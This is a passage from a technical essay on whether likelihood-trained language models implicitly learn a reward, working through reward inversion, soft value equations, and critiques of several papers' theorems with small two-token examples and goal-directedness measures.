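Likelihood training never uses the transition rule, but reward inversion does, because it requires the soft value of the next state. To find the reward that a model's logits imply for a token no writer chose, one can append the token and run the network again. This works because the transition rule is known as well as deterministic. A robot's motor may respond just as predictably, but if nobody knows the rule, someone has to try the command to find out the next state.

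Economists divide the work in the same way. In Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller's 1993 approach, the analyst first estimates the probability of each choice from the data, then solves for the reward. Kang notes that the second stage needs the transition probabilities, so any error in estimating them carries over into that stage.

One can use observed next states in place of a known transition rule, but random transitions then create a further problem. A natural way to enforce the soft value equations is to penalize the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r(s, a) + V(s′), where s′ is the observed next state. Kang shows that, without a discount, the average penalty equals the squared error one wants to measure plus the variance of V(s′). In the gamble that variance is 1.08, so even the correct Q is penalized. Because the variance depends on Q, minimizing the penalty pushes the learned Q away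 from the correct one, and more data of the same kind does not help. With deterministic transitions the variance is zero.

### A reward with a single weight

To see what changes when the reward class is small, suppose the demonstrations are AA half the time, AB a quarter of the time, and BA and BB an eighth of the time each. The only available reward is θ for every A, where θ is the single weight to fit.

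The first token does not affect the reward available from later tokens, so the soft value is the same after A as after B. The soft-optimal policy therefore chooses A with the same probability, p = e^θ/(e^θ + 1), at both positions. The demonstrated replies contain 2 × 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.375 A's on average, and the model's replies contain 2p A's on average. Equating the two gives p = 0.6875, which requires e^θ = 2.2, so θ = log 2.2, or about 0.79.

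A different class with one weight could reward only the complete reply AA. Its best fit gives AA the right probability and divides the remaining probability equally among the other replies.

| Reply | Demonstrations | Fit with a reward for each A | Fit with a reward for AA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.500 |
| AB | 0.250 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| BA | 0.125 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| BB | 0.125 | 0.098 | 0.167 |

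Neither class can match the data. In both cases, the average loss per reply is about 0.029 nats above the lowest possible loss, 1.213 nats (a nat is the unit of log-probability for natural logarithms). The two fits have nearly the same likelihood, although their errors differ. The first has the right number of A's but cannot represent the demonstrators' preference for AB over BA. A class with two weights, one for a first A and one for an A that follows an A, can fit the data exactly, with both weights equal to log 2.

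Each of these fits is still maximum likelihood. It minimizes the same cross-entropy as language-model training, but over fewer policies. If each A earns a reward, the policy must have the same two token probabilities after every prefix. If only AA earns a reward, the fitted policy chooses A with probability 2/3 at the prompt, 3/4 after A and 1/2 after B, and the single reward weight controls the first two of these probabilities together. A simple limit on rewards can thus become a complicated limit on logits, because the logits at one prefix include the value of everything that may follow.

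### The gradient in both forms

For the reward per A, the derivative of the average log-probability with respect to θ is 1.375 − 2p. At θ = 0 the policy chooses A half the time and the derivative is 0.375, so gradient ascent raises θ until the counts match. This is the feature matching of the original maximum-entropy method. A neural network that computes rewards has no fixed features, but Gleave and Toyer derive a similar formula for it. The derivative of V at the prompt is the expected sum of the reward derivatives over the policy's own texts. Since the log-probability of a text is R(y) − V(x), it follows that

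∂ log p(y | x)/∂θ = Σₜ ∂r(sₜ, yₜ)/∂θ − E[ Σₜ ∂r(s′ₜ, y′ₜ)/∂θ ]

where y′ is a text that the model itself generates and s′ₜ are its prefixes. The update raises rewards along the demonstrated text and lowers them along the model's own texts.

Likelihood training includes the second term even though it generates no texts. With logits as the parameters, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the logit of token a at a demonstrated prefix s is 1 − π(a | s) if the writer chose a, and −π(a | s) if not. Training therefore compares the writer's choice with the model's probabilities for the next token at each of the writer's prefixes. Sanghvi and colleagues prove that the two forms agree when Q comes from a reward. In the one-weight example, each demonstrated A contributes 1 − p and each demonstrated B contributes −p. Over a reply of two tokens, these add up to the number of A's minus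 2p, as before.

The logit form avoids solving the soft value equations only when the parameters define Q directly, without constraints. If they define a reward instead, the derivatives of Q depend on all the continuations, so training still requires solving those equations.

An unrestricted class corresponds to having one feature for every pair of a prefix and a next token. Matching the frequencies of all these features determines the entire distribution over texts. The maximum-entropy principle is used to choose among distributions with equal feature counts, but here there is only one such distribution.

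### Discounting

Gleave and Toyer raise the probability of each action to the power γᵗ, where t is the step number counted from zero, so its log-probability has a weight of γᵗ in the fit. Maximizing this *discounted likelihood* matches discounted feature counts, in which later features also count for less. With γ = 0.99, the token at step 100 has a weight of 0.37 and the token at step 500 has a weight below 0.01. Ordinary likelihood training gives both a weight of 1.

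If the reward class is unrestricted, these weights do not change the best fit. Each prefix in the token tree has a fixed length, so every next token that writers chose after it gets the same weight, and the best probabilities at that prefix stay the same.

When the model class is restricted, a better fit at one position can mean a worse fit at another. In the one-weight example, the demonstrators choose A with probability 0.75 at the first position and 0.625 at the second. Without discounting, the fitted probability of A is the average of the two, 0.6875. With γ = 1/2, the first position counts twice as much as the second, and the fitted probability rises to 0.708.

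The discount also changes the reward that corresponds to given logits, because reward inversion then subtracts γV instead of V. For the logits in the earlier table, the reward of a first A is 0 without a discount and 0.55 with γ = 1/2. We can't determine the right discount from the texts alone, because every γ allows the same policies when the class is unrestricted.

### Equal functions and different networks

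A fully unrestricted class gives each prefix its own set of Q-values. Most long prefixes occur only once in any collection of text. Fitting the model pushes the probability of the one token observed after such a prefix towards 1, and the gap between its Q-value and the others towards infinity. The likelihood doesn't depend on the Q-values for prefixes that never occur. Such a model would memorize its training texts and could not write new text well.

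Real language models avoid this by using the same parameters for every prefix, so an adjustment after one prefix also changes the predictions after others. The model's predictions for a new prompt depend on these shared parameters, which the equivalence between reward functions and Q functions does not constrain. The equivalence guarantees that every set of logits has a matching reward, but not that a network of the same size could compute this reward or that training a reward network on the same texts would find it.

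Training also proceeds differently when a network outputs rewards than when it outputs logits. Changing the logits after one prefix alters the implied rewards of only the tokens that can follow that prefix and the prefix's own last token. But if the reward of a late token changes, so does the soft value of every prefix leading to it, which may alter every earlier choice. Two such networks may therefore make different predictions after the same finite training, even if both could represent the demonstrator perfectly.

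Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, found a large difference of this sort in simulated houses. An agent received commands such as "go to X" or "move X to Y", along with camera-like views labelled by type of object. The dataset had 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts. Of these tasks, 1,004 were for training and 173 took place in new houses. The researchers trained one network to compute a reward from the view, the action and the command. They knew the dynamics of the training houses, so they could solve the soft value equations for those houses and use the exact gradient. The learned rewards carried over to new tasks and new houses, while a network trained to map commands and views directly to actions did poorly.

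The comparison does not isolate the effect of learning a reward, because the reward-based agent could practise in a new house by reinforcement learning before its evaluation, while the directly trained policy had to act immediately. The reward network also took only the current view as input, so the class of rewards it could represent was quite restricted. Fu and colleagues attribute the advantage to separating the reward from the planning, since a fruit bowl detector works in any house but the route to the bowl has to be planned again in each one. A language model trained by likelihood is like the direct policy. It performs no separate search when given a new prompt, so its logits must already contain the result of the planning.

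## The view that likelihood training learns a reward

Several research groups conclude from this equivalence that a language model trained only by likelihood has also learned a reward. They argue that the training loss is an inverse reinforcement learning objective, so the trained logits solve it. Reward inversion then turns the logits into a reward for every token, without further training or human ratings. If the people who wrote the training text were soft-optimal for some true reward, the recovered reward ranks replies almost as the true one would. Developers could therefore use it for reinforcement learning instead of training a separate reward model on human comparisons of replies.

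A theorem supports each step of this argument, but only some of the theorems establish anything about rewards. The others follow from defining the logits as Q-values.

### Logits as action values

In *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, Hao, Liu and Mou (2022) wanted a reward for each token because the usual automatic scores are available only at the end of a text and require a reference answer. They assume that a writer chooses each token with probability proportional to exp(q), where q is an action-value function. In Theorem 1, they state that if q and the network's logits have the same parameters, the likelihood loss equals the negative log-likelihood of the inverse reinforcement learning model, up to a constant that depends only on how often each prompt occurs.

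The prompt and transition factors drop out of the fit, as in the earlier breakdown of a demonstration's log-probability, which leaves the same softmax of the same function on both sides. The proof doesn't involve a reward or require q to satisfy the soft value equations. By the same proof, a spam filter trained by cross-entropy, with logits for "spam" and "not spam", would also be an inverse reinforcement learner.

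Three years later, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved a similar proposition in *Generalist Reward Models*, showing that trained logits solve an offline inverse reinforcement learning problem. They write that the proof "is mainly based on the definition". The substantive derivation is in their appendix, which starts from the maximum-entropy problem as a contest between two players. One chooses a reward under which the demonstrator outscores its strongest rival, and the other chooses the rival policy, whose score includes its entropy. Solving for the best rival, writing the reward in terms of Q and telescoping the soft values gives the likelihood of the demonstrations.

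A different group, Li and colleagues in *Beyond Imitation*, reaches the same result from the objective of IQ-Learn. For demonstrated texts, this objective is

J(Q) = E[ Σₜ (Q(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)) ] − E[V(x)]

The sum is the total reward that Q implies for the text, and subtracting V(x) from it gives a log-probability. Their Proposition 1 requires a discount factor of 1 and no penalty on the reward. This proof, like the appendix of *Generalist Reward Models*, derives the likelihood from a problem about rewards, whereas Theorem 1 of Hao and colleagues starts from the softmax.

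### A hard maximum in a soft model

To get from logits f to rewards, Hao and colleagues use

r(s, a) = f(s, a) − max over a′ of f(s followed by a, a′)

This is the classical optimality equation, but their writer chooses tokens by softmax, so the equation should use the soft value, or log-sum-exp, instead of the maximum. The two formulas give different rewards. In the earlier reward-inversion example, the network gave the replies AA, AB, BA and BB probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The hard maximum yields total rewards whose exponentials are 3, 1.5, 1 and 1. The soft-optimal policy for that reward has probabilities of 6/13, 3/13, 2/13 and 2/13, which differ from the network's.

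The difference also affects later reinforcement learning. With the hard maximum, each token that isn't the model's top choice lowers a text's reward by the log of the ratio between the top token's probability and its own. The best policy is therefore greedy decoding, which always picks the top token. With log-sum-exp, the best text is the one with the highest overall probability. Suppose a model starts a reply with A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent of the time, and A has ten equally likely continuations while B has one. The hard maximum ranks every A reply above the B reply by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Log-sum-exp ranks the B reply first, because it has probability 0.4 and each A reply has probability 0.06.

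Two further theorems in the paper concern errors in the logits. Theorem 2 bounds the error in the reward by a constant times the error in q. The constant can be 2, because changing every q by at most δ changes each of the two terms in the formula by at most δ. This is a valid result about reward inversion, but likelihood training cannot guarantee its premise that the logits are close to the true q, because the loss leaves an additive constant free at every prefix, as the paper notes.

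Theorem 3 shows that these constants do not affect the policy that later reinforcement learning finds, because they shift the reward of every continuation of a prefix by the same amount. Training can thus determine differences in total reward between replies to the same prompt, but not the reward of each token.

### The endogenous reward and human preferences

*Generalist Reward Models* uses the log-sum-exp formula and calls the result the *endogenous reward*. With a temperature α, it is

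r̂(s, a) = α log π̂(a | s) + V(s) − V(s followed by a)

where π̂ is the trained model. Apart from the factor α, the first term is the *own-log-probability reward*, which gives each token the log-probability that the model itself assigns to it. The soft values only move reward between earlier and later tokens, a change known as potential-based shaping. Over a whole reply they telescope, leaving α log π̂(y | x) + V(x). Of two replies to the same prompt, the endogenous reward therefore always favours the one that the model considers more probable.

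The paper acknowledges that nobody could recover the true reward r* in absolute terms, even with perfect knowledge of the demonstrators' policy, so its Theorem 1 concerns comparisons. The theorem assumes that the demonstrators are soft-optimal for r*, and that a judge prefers reply y to reply y′ with probability σ(r*(y) − r*(y′)), where σ is the logistic function. If H is the length of the replies and ε is the largest error in the model's log-probabilities over all prefixes and tokens, the preference probability computed from the endogenous reward differs from the true one by at most αHε/2.

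This theorem is substantive because r* must also predict which replies judges prefer. That assumption is strong. At temperature 1, if writers produce one reply nine times as often as another, judges must prefer it nine times out of ten. A different temperature changes that proportion, but judges must still prefer the more common reply more often. Yet people may often answer a hard question with "I don't know" while preferring a correct answer that few of them could have written.

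The error bound is also uninformative unless ε is very small. For replies of 500 tokens at temperature 1, it falls below 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities, only if ε is less than 0.004. Since ε is a maximum, rare tokens can determine its value. If writers choose a token once in a billion times and the model assigns it a probability of one in a million, the log-probabilities differ by 6.9, although both probabilities are negligible in practice.

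The paper also presents existing "generative verifiers" as special cases. These methods show a model a question and an answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. The answer is now part of the prompt, so V(x) can differ between answers and no longer cancels in comparisons between them. The paper omits V(x) here, which amounts to choosing logits whose soft value at that prompt is zero. The equivalence with inverse reinforcement learning does not imply this choice, though it may be a sensible convention.

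### Further training on the recovered reward

*Generalist Reward Models* also makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward improves the model that supplied it. Theorem 2 assumes that the true reward of each token lies between 0 and 1. The trained model's expected true reward then falls short of the demonstrators' by at most order H²ε, while the shortfall for a policy that maximizes the endogenous reward is at most order Hε. The paper attributes the difference to compounding errors, since a model that copies token by token can drift into prefixes where its predictions are worse. It argues that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward removes this problem.

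The linear bound follows from the error in the recovered reward. After shaping, the true and recovered rewards of a whole reply differ by α times a sum of H errors in log-probability, which is at most αHε. The recovered reward can be too low by this amount for the demonstrators' replies and too high by the same amount for the new policy's, so the total shortfall is at most 2αHε.

The contrast between H² and H is less informative because it compares two upper bounds and leaves out entropy. The demonstrators are assumed to maximize reward plus α times entropy. On this objective, any policy falls short of theirs by exactly α times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from theirs, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The trained model's shortfall is at most αHε, so its bound is already linear in length. Blondel and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Foster, Block and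 Misra that the number of demonstrations needed for behaviour cloning does not have to grow with the length of the task.

The reinforcement learning step changes the policy only because it leaves out entropy. If it included entropy at weight α, its optimum would be the original model. Suppose a model has copied the demonstrators perfectly, with the earlier probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the true total rewards are log 2, 0, −log 2 and −log 2. The demonstrators earn 0.17 on average. Reinforcement learning without entropy produces a policy that always writes AA and earns 0.69. When entropy is included, the demonstrators score 0.17 + 1.21 ≈ 1.39, while the new policy still scores 0.69 because its entropy is zero.

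This example had no copying error to correct, so the whole gain came from giving up variety. That may be an improvement when replies differ mostly because of mistakes, as in arithmetic, but it is a loss when there are several good ways to answer. A second round changes nothing because, as the paper notes, the new policy is already optimal for the reward one would extract from it.

Maximizing total log-probability has another side effect. Every additional token contributes a number that is zero or negative, so short replies have an advantage, as *Beyond Imitation* points out. Its authors therefore subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved halfway through training:

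r̂(s, a) = log π_final(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

Potential-based shaping does not justify this subtraction, because the total subtracted differs from reply to reply. The result is a new reward, which measures how much the second half of training raised a text's probability. The paper proves that an improvement on this new reward carries over to the true reward if it exceeds 2H times the largest error per token, where H is the number of tokens. For 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the improvement must exceed 10. The bound holds for any two reward functions, so it gives no independent reason to think this one is accurate.

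*Beyond Imitation* also argues that a reward is at least as stable to learn as a policy. Its Theorem 2 measures policy error by comparing how often the policy and the demonstrators visit each pair of a prefix and a token. The reward error is at most this policy error divided by μ, which measures the curvature of the penalty on the reward. But Proposition 1 equates likelihood training with the version that has no penalty, where μ is zero and the bound is infinite.

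A second problem is that the proof assumes the fitted policy matches the demonstrators exactly even with the penalty present. It follows that the fitted reward must be the one with the smallest penalty, regardless of the demonstrations. For a penalty on squared rewards, that reward is zero everywhere. One can repair the proof by comparing the policy with the penalized optimum instead of the demonstrators, but the theorem then concerns a different procedure from likelihood training.

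### Whole-text scores and lookahead

Blondel and colleagues use *energy-based models*, which give each complete reply a score R(x, y) and a probability proportional to exp(R). This is the trajectory-level model with R as the total reward. Their Proposition 1 is the one-to-one map between token rewards and logits already described, but they derive it from the chain rule of probability instead of from reinforcement learning.

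By Proposition 2, when both kinds of model are fitted to the same texts, r* minimizes the loss of the energy-based model if and only if the corresponding logits minimize the next-token loss. This follows from Proposition 1, because the map leaves the probability of every text unchanged and the two losses are therefore equal for each matched pair. The result requires functions flexible enough to fit the data perfectly, and it does not cover how easily training finds the optimum.

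Proposition 3 covers logits that are only approximately right. If no logit is off by more than δ and texts have at most T tokens, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the energy-based model to the next-token model is at most 2Tδ. This bound matters for *distillation*, which here means training a next-token model to imitate an energy-based one. Much of the reinforcement learning that developers apply to language models is distillation in this sense. It maximizes a reward R minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and the ideal solution is an energy-based model with probabilities proportional to p_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)).

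The reward here comes from outside the model, so renaming the logits would not prove the bound. But the bound is loose for small errors. For 500 tokens and δ = 0.01, it allows a divergence of 10 nats. The divergence at each step is half the variance of the logit errors under some distribution over tokens, so it cannot exceed δ²/2, and the total over 500 steps is at most 0.025 nats. Blondel and colleagues also cite a theorem that a Transformer can make δ as small as desired, but the construction needs internal vectors whose size grows with the vocabulary.

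The same map leads to a lookahead reading of logits. If Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s followed by a), then each logit includes the soft value of everything that may follow the token. In a plain-language summary for ICML 2026, Blondel and colleagues describe a perfect next-token predictor as "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance".

The equation alone is not evidence of planning, because reward inversion defines r so that the equation holds for every set of logits, including those of an untrained network. For example, if all logits are zero and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the prefix that follows a token normally has a soft value of 10.4. Reward inversion then assigns that token a reward of −10.4, so that the reward and the soft value add up to the token's logit of zero.

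This view is informative when the texts come from a process with its own goal. Suppose writers solve mazes by listing turns and always reach the exit. At the start, left and right may look equally good, but only left leads out. A model that predicts these texts accurately must strongly favour "left" as its first token, which requires information about the later turns. Minimising the next-token loss can therefore require lookahead, even though the loss scores one token at a time.

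Blondel and colleagues use this point to answer Bachmann and Nagarajan, who argued in 2024 that teacher forcing is shortsighted and leads to failures of planning. Blondel and colleagues think the objective is sound but its minimum is hard to reach. This is a good answer to the claim that the loss itself rules out planning, but it does not show that a given network has learned to plan, since the network may have learned shortcuts that work for most training texts.

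Blondel and colleagues also acknowledge that an energy-based model can process the complete text in both directions before scoring it, while a next-token model must estimate the value of all continuations from the prefix alone. They leave open how much harder the next-token model's task is to learn, and whether writing out intermediate reasoning helps.

### The claim that the recovered reward is unique

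Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, base a method for training reasoning models on the endogenous reward. In an appendix, they claim that the recovered reward is unique. They state that two rewards with the same optimal policy can differ by a shaping term Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)], where Φ is any function of the state. But they argue that the softmax removes this freedom, because the model must normalize its probabilities at every step, which "anchors" Φ.

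Because of normalization, the training texts do not determine a single reward. The softmax cancels any constant added to all the logits at a prefix, so many sets of logits fit the texts equally well, although each set determines one reward.

Chen and colleagues also call the recovered reward the "minimal-norm" one, and this condition could supply uniqueness. Among all rewards that differ only by shaping, exactly one has the smallest sum of squares. The following three rewards all produce the same probabilities for AA, AB, BA and BB as before:

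| Token | Inversion of the example logits | Own log-probability | Smallest sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0 | −0.29 | 0.35 |
| First B | −0.69 | −1.39 | −0.35 |
| A after A | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.52 |
| B after A | 0 | −1.10 | −0.17 |
| A after B | 0 | −0.69 | −0.17 |
| B after B | 0 | −0.69 | −0.17 |
| Sum of squares | 0.96 | 4.34 | 0.60 |

All of these columns give the same likelihood, so likelihood training does not select one. Selecting the last column requires adding the norm condition separately. It also requires choosing a norm, since weighting each square by how often the token occurs would select a different reward. Requiring every soft value to be zero would also fix the reward and give literal meaning to the idea that normalization anchors Φ, but the unique reward it gives is the own-log-probability reward in the middle column.

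The appendix also claims that, as training converges, the recovered reward approaches the one that generated the corpus. More data and a better network can bring the model's probabilities closer to the writers', but they cannot distinguish between the columns of the table. The claim holds token by token only if the writers' own reward satisfies the same norm condition, and the paper gives no reason to expect that it does.

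## The objection that the equivalence is empty

The own-log-probability reward, one of three rewards in the last table, raises a much broader objection. Every language model is soft-optimal for its own log-probabilities, however it got them. According to the objection, we therefore learn nothing about a trained model or its training from the fact that it is soft-optimal for some reward.

### The proof

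Take any model π that gives every token a positive probability, and set r(s, a) = log π(a | s). The soft value after the end token is zero. Suppose it is also zero at every prefix that is one token longer than s. Then

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + 0

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) = log Σₐ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0

We get V = 0 at every prefix by working back from the end of each text to the prompt, so the soft-optimal policy is exp(Q − V) = exp(log π) = π.

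The proof uses only the fact that π's probabilities sum to one. This is also true of an untrained network and of a network trained to make human writing as improbable as possible. A loaded die that lands on six half the time is soft-optimal for a reward of log ½ for a six and log ⅒ for each other number, but nobody would conclude from this that the die wants sixes.

The proof doesn't depend on the token dynamics either, since the future would still be worth zero with random transitions or a discount factor.

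Rafailov and colleagues call it "a rather interesting conclusion" that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025), which proposes a training method for step-by-step reasoning, includes the same claim as a proposition. The claim is true, but it holds for every possible model, so it can't be used to distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

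### Two descriptions of the same policy

In the two-token example, the model gives the replies AA, AB, BA and BB probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. One reward that produces this policy is zero at the first token and, at the second, log 4 for AA, log 2 for AB and zero for the other two. The reward that equals the model's own log-probability for each token is nonzero at both tokens.

| Choice | Reward at the end only | Q | Q − V | Own log-probability | Q | Q − V |
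|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0 | 1.79 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| First B | 0 | 0.69 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| A after A | 1.39 | 1.39 | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| B after A | 0.69 | 0.69 | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| A after B | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| B after B | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The policies are identical because the two Q − V columns are identical. The total rewards differ by log 8 for every reply, which is the soft value of the prompt under the first reward.

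The two rewards imply opposite explanations of how the model chooses its first token. If only complete replies earn a reward, the model prefers A because it leads to better replies, so the model appears to look ahead. Under the own-log-probability reward, whatever follows a token has a value of zero, and the model prefers A only because A has the higher immediate reward. Cao and colleagues call an agent of the second kind myopic. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the texts which explanation is right.

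The zero soft values also explain why likelihood training doesn't need texts generated by the model. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, one term of the gradient lowers the rewards along generated texts. When the reward is the model's own log-probability, that term is the expected derivative of log π over those texts, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one for any parameters.

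*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to analyse a linear variant of SPIN, a method that contrasts each demonstrated reply with one the model has just generated. The paper proves that the average update in this variant is exactly that of ordinary likelihood training. The generated replies only estimate a partition function that always equals one.

### What optimizing this reward does

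If a model is already soft-optimal for its own log-probabilities, training it further on them changes it only if the weight on entropy changes. Suppose an agent maximizes expected reward plus α times entropy. Dividing this objective by α gives the standard problem with every reward divided by α. The total reward of a text is log π(y | x), so the trajectory-level formula gives

p(y | x) ∝ exp( log π(y | x) / α ) = π(y | x)^(1/α)

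The solution raises the probability of each complete text to the power 1/α and then normalizes. In the example it gives:

| Reply | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 1/2 | α → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 |
| AB | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0 |
| BA | 0.18 | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0 |
| BB | 0.18 | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0 |

At α = 1 the result is the original model. Smaller values concentrate the probability on the most likely texts, and as α approaches 0 only the most likely text remains. The endogenous reward leads to the same result because, for a given prompt, its total is the log-probability rescaled and shifted by a constant.

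Instead of rewarding entropy, developers usually penalize a model for moving away from a reference model. If the reference is the original model and the penalty has weight β, the solution is proportional to π^(1 + 1/β). A weight of 1 squares the probabilities, as α = 1/2 does. A weight of 0.1 raises them to the eleventh power, which gives AA a probability of 0.9995.

Lowering α sharpens the distribution over whole replies, while lowering a language model's sampling temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately. Take the earlier model that starts with A 60 percent of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, and otherwise writes a single B reply. At a sampling temperature of 1/2, it starts with A 69 percent of the time. The policy proportional to π² starts with A only 18 percent of the time, because each A reply has a probability of 0.06, and squaring shrinks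 that proportionally more than it shrinks B's 0.4. The soft value after A is now −1.15 instead of zero, so the agent has begun to avoid prefixes with many possible continuations.

The equivalence holds even when the original model's probabilities are poor. If an untrained network gives each of 32,000 tokens, including the end token, the same probability, its most likely text is the empty reply. Training it to maximize its own log-probabilities without an entropy term would make it write nothing. When the same procedure improves a trained model, the improvement depends on which texts that model makes likely, and that comes from its training data rather than from the equivalence.

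### Older forms of the objection

Ng and Russell already had to deal with the uninformative zero reward in 2000, and there are other uninformative rewards. Cao and colleagues observe that if an agent has one best action in each state, a reward that is positive for that action and zero for all others explains its behaviour perfectly. Once entropy is added, the zero reward no longer explains all behaviour, but a reward equal to the agent's own log-probabilities does.

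The soft values that a policy leaves open can be any function v of the state, as Cao and colleagues prove. At temperature 1 the corresponding reward is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Setting v to zero everywhere gives log π. The theorem covers discounted tasks that never end. The same formula holds for tasks of limited length, where v must equal the given reward in the final state.

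Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how rational a person is. They describe the person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. They then construct three explanations that fit every deterministic policy:

- the person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is;
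- the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and greedily maximizes it;
- the person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and greedily minimizes it.

The greedy-maximization explanation is the deterministic counterpart of the own-log-probability reward. In both cases the reward is a copy of the policy, and the demonstrator does not need to plan ahead. Maximum-entropy methods avoid the other two explanations by assuming from the start that the demonstrator is soft-optimal. But every policy that gives all actions positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so no set of demonstrations could count against that assumption.

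Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar argument about whether advanced AI systems must have goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply from AI Impacts, restates his argument that any behaviour, even a creature's twitching, maximizes expected utility for some utility function. So calling a system a utility maximizer does not by itself predict that it will pursue anything in the ordinary sense.

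Shah's argument is strongest when utility can depend on an agent's whole history, because a utility function can then reward whatever the agent actually did. If utility depends only on the present state of the world, the agent has to bring about the states that the function rewards, and many behaviours fail to do so. In text, the present state is a prefix, which records every earlier choice. A reward on prefixes can therefore express anything that a utility function on histories can.

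Perhaps the closest published form of the objection to the language-model results is in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). They write that computing a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs "would not be very insightful", since a flexible enough class of utility functions can make any deterministic policy look maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They were discussing a limitation of their own measure, not the claim that likelihood training learns a reward. The objection to that claim follows directly from Cao and colleagues' theorem.

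The objection shows only that a description which fits everything can't be evidence that language models have goals. It isn't evidence that they lack goals, and it doesn't apply to theorems that also predict human judges' preferences.

### A new description can still be useful

One reply is that mathematicians often gain something by rewriting a problem, even though the rewritten problem has the same solutions. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is an example. Developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt and ask people which is better. In the classical method, they train a reward model to predict these judgments and then use reinforcement learning to maximize its reward r, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from a reference model. The ideal result is

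π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z(x). The Z term is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare them. Developers can therefore replace the reward with the log-ratio and train the model directly on the judgments, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Rafailov and colleagues extended the derivation to individual tokens. Their extension implies that searching for likely text under a DPO model amounts to searching for text with a high learned reward. They tested this with beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at each step, and found a meaningful improvement over the DPO model's ordinary output.

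The rewriting was useful here, but the information about quality came from the human judgments. Without them, the same algebra would still assign a reward to the model, but we would have no reason to think that anyone preferred the replies with high reward.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the rewriting does little by itself. Suppose the reward class contains exactly the own-log-probability rewards of the policies that a developer could train. Then fitting a reward to the judgments and finding its soft-optimal policy gives the same policy as fitting a policy to the judgments directly. In their words, maximum likelihood is "invariant to reparameterization". The theorem assumes perfect optimization and no reference model, but they prove a similar result with a reference model under a further assumption.

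So the equivalence can justify a new algorithm or let us apply a theorem from one field in the other, but it can't support the claim that a model has learned what the writers of its training text wanted.

### Restricting what the reward can depend on

The claim that a model is soft-optimal becomes testable once the reward class excludes some policies. For instance, the class that rewarded each A equally could not fit the two-token demonstrations. MacDermott and colleagues use this idea to define *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. Given a proposed utility function, they search its soft-optimal policies at every level of competence for the one that best predicts the agent's actions. The score is that policy's average log-probability for the actions minus the average log-probability under random choice.

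In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting policy also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and has an average log-probability of −0.50. Random choice has an average of −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

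Suppose a mouse always runs left and reaches the cheese half the time. The hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts its movements no better than chance, so the mouse scores zero. If the utility function may depend on the direction of movement, the same mouse scores 0.69, because the hypothesis that it likes running left predicts its movements perfectly.

The same calculation works for the two-token replies. The table compares the example model with one that always writes AA and one that chooses at random.

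| What the reward may depend on | Example model | Always AA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the text | 0.173 | 1.386 | 0 |
| The number of A's | 0.152 | 1.386 | 0 |
| Whether the two letters match | 0.032 | 0.693 | 0 |

With no restriction, the score is the entropy of random choice minus the entropy of the model, which measures only how predictable the model is. A broken model that repeats one token forever would score higher than an excellent model of human writing. The restricted rows are more informative because they show how much of that predictability a particular preference accounts for. In the example model, a preference for A's accounts for most of it, while a preference for matching letters accounts for very little.

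Reversing the sign of the utility function doesn't change the measure's result, so a mouse that reliably avoids cheese gets the same goal-directedness score with respect to cheese as one that reliably finds it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a version that gives negative scores to policies that do worse than random.

They tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent must reach the top right corner without stepping off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it upwards. They mixed the best policy with 10 to 90 percent random moves. As the randomness grew, the score for the true reward fell towards zero. The score also fell for the best reward that a small neural network could find among rewards that depend only on the agent's position.

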